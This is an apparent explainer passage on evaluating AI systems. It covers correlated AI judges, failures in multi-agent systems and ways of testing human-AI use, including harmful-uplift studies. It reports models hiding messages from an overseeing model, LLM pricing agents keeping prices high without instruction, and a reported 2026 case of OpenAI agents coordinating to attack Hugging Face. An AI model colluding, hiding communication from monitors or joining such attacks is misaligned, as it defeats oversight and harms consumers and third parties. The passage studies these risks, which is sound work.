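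Kohli's results are better evidence that models really share errors, because 100 people labelled each item. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.7 independent votes. But judges can also all differ from people in the same way because their instructions don't explain how people apply the categories. Most of the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested graded language learners' essays more harshly than the human raters did, and the researchers suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. An organisation could fix that kind of shared error by writing better instructions.

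### When a correlated checker is worth having

A correlated checker can still catch many errors. In the example with *m* = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, adding the second checker reduces missed errors from 10% to 5.5%. It catches 45% of the errors the first missed, whereas an independent checker would catch 90%. By the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, the correlated checker is worth half as much as an independent one, which may still be far more than the cost of a few seconds of computing.

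In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a top-tier model reviewing another model's work found 58% of factual errors and 53% of inconsistencies. But on code, only about 36% of the errors it reported were real, so a developer would spend much of her time dismissing false alarms.

Correlation does more harm when people treat agreement as proof. Suppose a developer compares two systems on 100 prompts, using ten judges. Her 1,000 votes amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of this size from one category of RewardBench. When they treated every vote as independent, 79% of samples showed a statistically significant difference, compared with 52% when they counted each prompt once. A developer who makes this mistake could release a new model because she believes it is better, when her evidence does not establish that.

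The same problem affects filtered training data. A developer who keeps only the examples that most judges approve removes many errors that only one judge makes, but keeps errors that most judges share. A model trained on those examples could then learn the shared errors.

### Ways to make checks more independent

A less capable model is one source of different errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading judges and smaller open-weight ones, whose developers publish them for anyone to run. But the smaller judges were wrong about a third of the time. For two checkers with different miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the formula becomes

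P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ·√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)·*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Suppose a leading judge is wrong on 80 of 1,000 pairs, and a person reviews every pair on which a second judge disagrees with it. The measured accuracies and correlations imply roughly these results:

| Second judge | Pairs to review | Errors of the first judge among them |
|---|---|---|
| another leading model (8% wrong, ρ = 0.56) | 65 | 32 |
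| a smaller model (34% wrong, ρ = 0.07) | 348 | 44 |

The smaller model exposes 12 more errors but adds 283 pairs to review. The extra review could be worthwhile for decisions about cancer treatment, but hardly for ranking chatbot replies.

A second checker that misses almost everything also adds little, even if its misses have a low correlation with the first checker's. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the correlation between the human testers' misses and the classifier's was only about 0.09, but the testers caught too few commands to add much.

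Changing the instructions does not seem to make models more independent. When Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the possible answers, the nine judges still provided about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9.

Giving the second checker different evidence is more promising. In the experiments with panels of judges, every judge read the same text, so none had a fact that the others lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that even the model that wrote an answer can check it usefully if it looks up a source or repeats a calculation to test a particular claim. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to panels, describing a system that sends a claim to be checked against sources when the judges approve it but the risk of a shared error is high. Neither the argument nor the design shows how far this lowers ρ. Two checkers that consult the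 same mistaken web page will still fail together, so the sources need to be independent too.

Software tests and proof checkers could provide more independence. They apply fixed rules, so they do not repeat a model's mistakes about what a program does. But they can still reflect its misunderstanding of the task. For example, a model told to write a program that rounds prices down might misread the instruction and round them to the nearest penny. If the same model writes the tests, the program will probably pass. Someone who has read the original instruction separately should therefore write the tests, or at least the expected results. Hossain and colleagues and Kohli measured correlations only between models' judgements, so their results do not apply to such tests.

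A person with separate information can also notice things that are missing from a model's input. Clinical history helped radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, but we can't infer from this how often the radiologists and the AI missed the same disease. Kohli estimates that ten people reading the same sentences provide between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate is approximate because it treats people as interchangeable. The people also had the same information as the models, so a doctor who has examined the patient could be more independent still.

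## What new failures appear when many AI systems interact?

Two AI judges can miss the same error without affecting each other, but other failures happen only because one system responds to another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept adjusting to each other's prices in 2011 until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million.

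Suppose one pricing program always charges 1% less than its rival, to be the cheapest, and the other always charges 25% more, because its seller has better reviews. Against a rival that stays at $50, the first would charge $49.50 and the second $62.50, both sensible prices. When they react to each other, each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375. A book that starts at $50 passes $24 million after 62 rounds. Neither seller would have found the problem by testing its program against a fixed price.

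A *multi-agent system* consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or affect one another's results. Developers build some of these systems on purpose, while others form when separate companies' agents interact in a market or on a website. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that interactions can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, so checking each component is no substitute for checking the whole system.

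### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate.

In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the US convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of moving left. Either convention works if every driver follows it, but in simulated traffic the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the copies on conflicting conventions, the experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Cars in one country would normally follow the same rule, but agents from different developers could easily differ on less visible conventions,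 such as which of them confirms a booking.

Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* to mean any case where agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. For example, an assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If everyone's assistant does this, restaurants will turn people away while their tables stand empty. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested how well 15 language models shared a lake's fish, a common pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

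*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, usually because it harms others. The standard example is sellers who keep prices high together, but collusion could also defeat one AI system's checks on another. Motwani and colleagues (2024) told a model to hide a message in ordinary-looking text so that a second model could read it and an overseeing model would not detect it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, both without special training for the task. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment does not measure how likely they are to collude without being told to.

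Better models should reduce miscoordination, since agents that communicate well can agree on a plan. Hammond and colleagues do not expect better models to reduce conflict or collusion, which may get worse as agents become more capable of pursuing the interests they serve.

They also list seven conditions that make all three failures more likely. Agents may hold private information, or be unable to make promises that others can trust. An error or an attack can spread through a network from one agent to many, and agents that adapt to each other can set off feedback loops. Competition may favour aggressive agents. A group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has, and connections between agents give attackers new ways in.

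The effect of competition can differ sharply between models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play repeated rounds of a game in which cooperation benefits the group, and let later generations inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini groups often fell below 60%. The models had similar capabilities, so a company that compared only their scores on separate tasks would probably not have predicted this difference.

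### How errors pass along a chain

When one agent's output becomes another's input, small error rates compound. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and each step is right 98% of the time. If one uncorrected error ruins the result, the job succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The table shows what happens if someone checks every step and corrects the errors found.

| Share of errors the check catches | Errors left per step | Jobs that succeed |
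|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 67% |
| half | 1% | 82% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 96% |

This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. In practice, errors may cluster on the hardest jobs, so more jobs finish without any. In the extreme case where the same 2% of jobs go wrong at every step, 98% succeed even without checks. The calculation also assumes that checks never spoil correct work and catch errors equally well at every step. A checker that tends to miss the kinds of errors the agents make will catch fewer errors than its test results suggest.

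A single check at the end would work as well as earlier checks if it caught the same share of the individual errors. Earlier checks are useful mainly because errors are easier to find and fix before other work hides them. A check at the end may also come too late if a step has already sent money or deleted a file.

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on how information degrades along a chain of AI rewrites. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, for example for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, they tested whether GPT-3.5 could still answer ten factual questions from the text. It answered about 96% correctly at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. Some of this loss may be harmless, because a short, funny version of an article will leave things out. The experiment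 does not separate facts that disappeared from facts that became false. Newer models would probably preserve more facts.

Later agents can also make a weak result look stronger. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's views, and pressure to agree led them to drop a minority view that was correct. In either case, a person who saw only the final answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

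### Are teams of agents better than one?

Developers often divide work among agents, with one planning a program, another writing it and a third testing it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that such teams often do little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks. To find out why, they collected records of seven widely used systems at work. They closely examined 150 of these records to define 14 types of failure, then extended the analysis to more than 1,600.

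The failures fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), citing an earlier version with just over 200 records, reports that 42% concerned how developers had specified the task and the agents' roles, 37% coordination between the agents, and 21% checking the work. Coordination failures include agents restarting a conversation, drifting from the task or ignoring what another agent has told them (*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, 2026). These figures suggest that people could prevent many of the failures by writing better instructions and deciding more clearly when a job is finished.

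*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the seven systems failed on between 41% and 87% of tasks. These rates depend heavily on how hard the tasks were, so they are a poor guide to how often such systems fail in real work. A language model labelled most of the records and agreed with human experts 94% of the time, which is good enough for identifying common problems but less reliable for rare ones.

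*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better models alone will not fix these failures, because even an organisation of capable members can fail if it is badly structured. Meiklejohn reports that in one of their tests, adding a check against the overall goal improved results by 15.6%. This supports their view that structure matters, but it does not show how many of the failures would remain with the stronger models released since.

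Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, compared team structures more directly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. Their "error amplification" measure estimates the extra computing work that failures between agents cause, with a single agent set at 1. The last column below divides each design's average failure rate by the single agent's.

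| Design | Tasks completed | Error amplification | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| one agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| separate agents, answers joined without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| a coordinator that assigns and checks work | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| a coordinator, plus messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

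The most striking result is that errors grow 17.2-fold without a coordinator and 4.4-fold with one, but Kim, Gu and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Teams without a coordinator could not have failed 17 times as often as a single agent, which already failed on more than half of the tasks. The 17.2 figure is also hard to interpret because agents in that design never exchanged messages and the paper recorded no coordination failures among them. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant relationship with success.

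The completion rates are a better guide. Teams with a coordinator completed tasks at a rate 9 percentage points higher than separate agents, but no higher than a single agent, and they needed nearly four times as many turns. The coordinator therefore seems to have prevented losses that dividing the work would have caused. Separate agents might also have done better if the software had compared their answers or taken a vote instead of just combining the answers.

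The results behind these averages varied widely by task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63.1%, probably because agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, and every kind of team did worse, with success rates between 17.0% and 34.6%. A single agent crafted a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, and used much of its budget on messages between them.

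Agents in teams with a coordinator less often overlooked facts established earlier, but 1.8% of their errors or runs involved a new problem, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments. This figure was 12.4% in teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that using a team of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, this could make teams unnecessary for more kinds of work. But the study fixed the total computing time, so each team member had less than an agent working alone. A company willing to pay for more computing time might still benefit from a team above the 45% level. The evidence is also limited because two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks each.

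### Agents in markets

Agents that work for different people have different goals, such as a low price for a buyer and a high price for a seller. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market for studying how such agents interact. Some agents act for businesses, and others act for invented customers by searching for businesses, asking questions, negotiating and paying. Researchers can measure how well the customers do overall and whether agents favour some sellers unfairly or fall for manipulation. A seller's agent could pass every test of politeness and accuracy and still persuade buyers' agents to accept bad deals, which would only show up in a test that includes both sides.

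Sellers' agents can also harm buyers by the way they respond to each other. Economists call it *autonomous algorithmic collusion* when programs reach prices above the competitive level without being designed to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models do this. Two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products, and after each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, or reveal that the competitor was also a computer. The agents could not message each other.

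The agents quickly and consistently reached prices well above the competitive level. This can happen without any agreement. Suppose each seller earns £100 a week while both prices are high and £40 a week once both are low. A seller that undercuts its rival earns £150 in the first week, £50 more than before. If the rival then cuts its own price and keeps it low, the first seller earns £60 less every week afterwards. An agent that optimises for long-term profit and predicts this retaliation will keep its price high.

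Fish and colleagues found evidence that the models reasoned roughly like this. When they rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also appeared to respond to low prices with low prices of their own for several rounds.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions also affected profits. One set repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. A regulator searching either set for an order to collude would find none. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, the main result also held with GPT-5.2, which is much more capable than the models in the original experiments.

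Other experiments suggest that collusion can take forms other than high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the markets among themselves.

### Does this happen in real markets?

Earlier experiments on algorithmic collusion mostly used a simple learning method called Q-learning. Sceptics doubted that companies would adopt it, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. Fish and colleagues reply that language models avoid the training problem, since they are already trained, and that they perform well in many settings. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a follow-up to their work, also treats language models as plausible candidates for setting real prices.

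Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's market for second-hand goods, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a study by Adams and colleagues (2026), which found that AI's share of pricing jobs had risen more than tenfold since 2010 and that profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The faster growth in margins is weak evidence of collusion, because software that predicts demand better could raise margins without coordination between rivals, and firms that adopt it may differ from others in many ways.

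Stronger evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms became widespread in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) compared margins before and after stations adopted them. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across markets with any competition. Better demand forecasts alone would not obviously explain why margins rose so much more where a station had only one rival. But the algorithms were not language models, and stations were not randomly assigned to use them.

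The laboratory results show that language models can keep prices high without being told to, and the petrol study suggests that simpler algorithms have done so in a real market. Nobody has yet shown language models doing this in a real market. Markets with many sellers, frequent newcomers or managers who overrule the software may not behave like an experiment with two agents. Airline routes with two carriers are more worrying because they resemble the experiment more closely.

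Companies may be responsible even if nobody intended the result. Fish and colleagues quote Glad, a US Department of Justice official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." It is less clear which law would apply, because existing rules may not cover some forms of AI collusion, according to Hammond and colleagues.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Interactions between automated systems caused problems long before language models. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. As high-speed trading programs reacted to the market and to one another, trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before.

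In a feedback loop of this kind, a falling price leads some programs to sell, which pushes the price down further and sets off more selling. Each program may be following a rule that protects its owner when others behave normally. According to Hammond and colleagues, later research did not find that the high-speed programs caused the crash, but experts widely accept that these programs contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The case is therefore good evidence that automated trading can make a shock worse, but weaker evidence that it can start one.

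The speed was a large part of the danger, because 15 minutes gives people little time to work out what is happening. Agents built on language models could add another risk. If many of them use the same few models, they may interpret news in the same way and all sell at once, even if their owners have no contact with each other.

Trading stopped temporarily during the crash. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses for other groups of adaptive agents when their behaviour crosses a set threshold, or limit how many agents can interact. Such controls would be easier to enforce on a stock exchange, which can monitor and halt all its trades, than among shopping agents spread across thousands of websites.

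### Who can see what agents do together?

A company can fail to keep AI agents apart even when it runs all of them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work independently on a test found one another, and that roughly 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. When agents come from different companies, each provider usually has records only of its own agents.

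*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the failures that Cemri and colleagues catalogued with those of agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some problems become worse in this setting, and others appear only there. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent had the ability it needed, and neither side's records would show an error.

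The people harmed may see even less. The agents in the pricing experiment exchanged no messages for an investigator to find. Each company's records would show an agent trying to earn a profit, as instructed, and a customer would see only a high price. To detect the pattern, someone would need every seller's prices over time, the kind of data researchers used to study the German petrol stations.

Hammond and colleagues discuss several ways to make such failures easier to detect. An *agent identity* would be a lasting identifier that an agent presents whenever it acts, like a car's number plate. Tamper-evident logs would record what agents did in a form that reveals later changes. The two would be most useful together, since an investigator could use the identities to match different companies' logs and reconstruct the whole exchange. Companies could also document which models and services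 their agents depend on, so regulators could see when many apparently separate products rely on the same one.

These measures have gaps. A criminal could run an agent without an identity, unless websites refused to deal with such agents. A tamper-evident log reveals changes to its entries, but not what someone left out. Hammond and colleagues also warn that monitoring could invade the privacy of the people agents serve. They present these measures mostly as directions for research and do not test whether the measures would have caught any of the failures described here.

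Companies that share logs with each other could encourage collusion. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises companies not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat publishing it as communication with competitors. Companies would therefore have to send pricing records to a regulator or another independent body rather than to competitors.

Incident reporting would help with failures that look trivial from one side. A bookseller who noticed the $24 million textbook might have just corrected the price. If both sellers had reported it to the same place, somebody could have seen that the two programs were driving each other's prices up. Hammond and colleagues want companies and government AI safety institutes to share information about security weaknesses and coordinate their response to incidents. Commercial secrecy makes companies reluctant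 to do this, and it also makes it harder to test their agents together before release. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that information about harm has to reach someone who can act on it. When the agents come from several companies, governments would first have to decide who that is.

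## How can the whole system be tested?

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot can safely tell patients how urgently they need care. The table lists five ways to find out. Each generally costs more or exposes more patients to risk than the one before, but comes closer to how people will use the chatbot.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | gaps in knowledge, harmful answers | what people ask, notice and do |
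| Simulated users | problems that arise over a conversation, such as failing to ask for a missing fact | human behaviour that the simulator does not reproduce |
| Controlled study with real users | whether the AI changes people's decisions, and how | rare errors, slow loss of skill, the pressures of real work |
| Staged release with a comparison group | effects on real patients, including unexpected ones | very rare harms, and effects that spread to the comparison group |
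| Monitoring after release | rare harms, changes over time | harm that nobody reports, and what would have happened without the AI |

In a staged release, the hospital gives the chatbot to some clinics first. It should choose them at random, because clinics that volunteer may already be better run. The Swedish mammography trial made a similar comparison, but randomly assigned individual women.

### What the cheaper tests measure

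A model can answer thousands of test questions overnight, but its score may be hard to interpret. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether recorded sessions by AI agents were unsafe. In 52.7% of the records, they were. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe sessions that the model flags) with precision (the share of flagged sessions that really are unsafe):

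F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program that labels every session "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five had some ability to tell safe sessions from unsafe ones.

Models can also rank differently on different safety benchmarks. Among 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score for not completing harmful tasks and the worst for recognising harmless sessions. It is a small model, so it may have failed at some of the harmful tasks because it was unable to do them.

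Simulated users let developers test whole conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 LLM simulators playing customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A company that required a 70% success rate before release could therefore have approved the agent based on simulator results, even though it fell short with people.

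The simulated users were more cooperative than real people. They gave more details at once and made fewer accusations when a conversation went badly. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The simulated patients in the Oxford study also did better than real people. An agent that fails with such cooperative users will probably fail with real ones, but success with them is weaker evidence of how it will do with real people.

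Zhou and colleagues also found that the benchmark's automatic score often disagreed with the people who had played the customers. The customers judged that 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those marked as successes were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither measure is fully reliable, because the automatic score can reject a valid solution that its designers did not expect, and a customer may not notice that the agent has booked the wrong flight.

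### Person alone, AI alone and both

A controlled study needs three groups, or *arms*: people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. People working alone should still have their usual tools, such as a search engine, or the study will exaggerate the benefit of AI.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports results for novices alone, novices with language models, and models alone. The 57 novices were given computer-based biology tasks from eight benchmarks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone scored higher than the novices with model access.

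Without the AI-alone results, this would look like a successful partnership, even though the novices got less from the models than the models could provide. The results for people working alone show that the AI more than tripled the novices' accuracy. If those results were missing, the novices would seem only to have made the AI's results worse. A developer worried about what a model enables novices to do needs the comparison with people alone, while a hospital deciding whether to keep a doctor in the process also needs the comparison with the AI alone.

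The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, where assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model 0.211. This could be synergy, but the evidence is weak because a few participants had found exam questions online and only ten of the 57 novices worked on the written tests.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that found no benefit from AI assistance in completing the core task. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the core task, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) in the internet-only group.

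The two studies used similar models, so their results may differ because they tested different kinds of work. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn more from watching a technique than from reading about it.

But the trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis.

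The trial had no AI-alone arm, since a chatbot cannot work at a laboratory bench. This makes it harder to tell whether the novices received bad advice or misapplied good advice. Their transcripts suggest that bad advice was at least part of the problem, because the models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks.

### Measuring harmful uplift

Researchers call the improvement that AI brings over existing tools *uplift*. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that developers routinely measure *harmful capability uplift*, or how much a model increases people's ability to do harm. Because researchers can't ask participants to carry out real attacks, they have to use safer tasks that require similar abilities. The proposed measure is a ratio:

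*U* = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference. The figures above give a ratio of about 3.4 for the computer-based tasks and 0.79 for the laboratory trial. (Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy.) Dividing instead by the result for people alone or AI alone, whichever is better, gives a measure of synergy.

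Developers usually publish a safety report, called a *system card*, with a new model. It may include benchmark scores, experts' ratings of the model's answers and the results of *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. These results can show that a model gives dangerous information, but not whether its user could have done just as well with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues want system cards to report results for all three arms, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals.

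Some developers already run uplift studies, but their reports often leave out basic details. Of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four do not give a sample size, and data are available for only one.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to decide in advance how much uplift would be dangerous, and to claim safety only if they can rule out that much. Their example is a fivefold increase. The laboratory trial is reassuring by that standard, because the upper limit of its confidence interval is 2.62, but it would not be if a doubling were considered dangerous.

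The ratio is hard to use when few people succeed without AI. If nobody does, it becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has given people a new ability. In a study with ten people per group, one lucky success with AI could trigger that warning. The ratio also doesn't show how many people gain the ability. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% gives a ratio of 5, while a rise from 20% to 60% gives only 3, so a system card should also state the success rates.

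*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, by contrast, that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, rather than try to establish statistically whether uplift occurred. Such descriptions can help explain a result, for example by showing why novices preferred videos. But a developer that has promised extra safeguards above a certain level of uplift still needs an estimate of the uplift.

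### Why rare errors escape user studies

Suppose 300 patients use the hospital's chatbot in a study and none receives dangerous advice. If the true rate of dangerous advice were 1%, the chance of no patient receiving any would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The study therefore can't confidently rule out a rate just below 1%. If the hospital then gave the chatbot to 100,000 patients a year, nearly 1,000 could receive dangerous advice.

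Statisticians call the general version of this result the *rule of three*. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A study comparing the chatbot with ordinary care would need far more, about 235,000 patients in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in severe errors from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

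The rule assumes the trials are independent, but in user studies each participant often completes several. Suppose 30 people each did ten of the 300 trials, and the correlation between the same person's results was 0.1. By the formula given earlier for panels of AI judges, the study would contain about as much information as 158 independent trials, so the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 1.9%.

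Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring the AI's errors and people's responses to them separately. Automated tests can run a model hundreds of thousands of times to estimate how often it makes a severe error, if there is a reliable way to recognise one. Researchers can then plant such errors to find out how often people miss them, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If the model makes a severe error in 1 of 10,000 cases and people miss 60% of planted errors, about 6 in 100,000 cases will end with an uncorrected severe error. The real figure could be higher, because people may be more alert when they see an error every few minutes than when they see one a year.

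Monitoring after release covers many more cases. An error that happens once in 10,000 visits should happen about ten times in 100,000 visits, but the hospital can count only the errors somebody notices. A clinic may never learn that a patient it sent home became seriously ill. The hospital also needs a comparison group to tell whether ten such errors are more than its doctors would have made without the chatbot.

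### Testing groups of agents

Testing one agent, with or without a person, can't reveal harm that arises only when agents interact. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine focus on groups of agents and cover problems such as collusion, leaks of private information, and one compromised agent manipulating the others.

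Some of these benchmarks give good reason to test the group as a whole. AgentLeak checks for private information in the messages that agents send each other as well as in their final output. Checking only the final output missed 41.7% of the violations. In SafeAgents, attacks on one set of tasks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a team with a central coordinator.

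All nine benchmarks use artificial environments and give the agents a limited set of tools. Only two had passed peer review by early 2026. Six measure safety but not whether the agents did anything useful, so a group that refused every request could get a perfect score. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests how failures spread from agent to agent, or how agents coordinate over long periods in systems that people use.

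Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the 40 benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). With so few models and benchmarks, the result does not rule out some agreement. All four benchmarks test agents individually, so it is still unclear whether benchmarks for groups agree more.

### When models change faster than studies

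People often object that human studies take months and that developers may replace the model before the results appear. During the eight-week laboratory trial, two new models came out, and the researchers gave participants access to both. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the same model version throughout a study. This makes it clear which version the researchers tested, but few people may still use that version when the results appear.

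Even when a study's results are out of date, researchers can reuse its tasks, scoring and analysis to repeat it much faster with a new model. The paper offers 33 guidelines for such trials, drawn partly from medicine and economics, and warns researchers to watch for people in the control group who use AI anyway.

A standing panel of trained participants would also save time on recruitment, but its members would improve with practice. The unaided raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments became more accurate from round to round. Each new study would need its own control group, or researchers might credit the new model with improvements that came from practice. The panel would also need new members regularly, because experienced ones would no longer represent ordinary users.

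Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to forecast a new model's uplift, based on how the two were related in earlier models. Researchers would then run human studies only as spot checks or when the forecast passed a set threshold. This could save a great deal of work, but the forecasts need data from many comparable studies. The nine evaluations the paper lists are a poor basis for this because they used different tasks and often did not report sample sizes.

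Better simulated users could also reduce the need for human studies. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Developers would report whether the agents ranked in the same order with people as with simulated users.

Evidence is mixed on whether simulators can become realistic enough. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which collected 909 conversations between people and AI, found that simulators improved when given profiles of real users. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on conversations from *ChatBench*, which raised its correlation with people's actual accuracy on new questions by 0.22 to 0.26.

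But in Zhou and colleagues' study, the four simulators trained specially to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 out of 100 for realism. The best general model scored 76.0, and different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Rewriting GPT-5-mini's instructions to make it behave more like a person lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6. Chang and colleagues may have succeeded because they trained and tested their simulator on the same kind of task. If so, a simulator that works for exam questions would need new human data before anyone used it to test medical advice.

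Simulated users need to reproduce the range of real users' behaviour as well as the average, because the users most at risk may be unusual. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) therefore sorts behaviour into clusters and compares how common each cluster is among real and simulated users.

Staged release avoids much of the delay, because the company tests the version it is about to use. The company could give an updated chatbot to a randomly chosen tenth of its users and compare them with the rest for a few weeks. This would miss harms that take longer to appear or that the company does not measure. It would also expose people to the new version before anyone knew it was safe. Staged release therefore suits a small update better than a model that might give its users dangerous new abilities. For such a model, the company should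 study uplift before release, even if that takes months.
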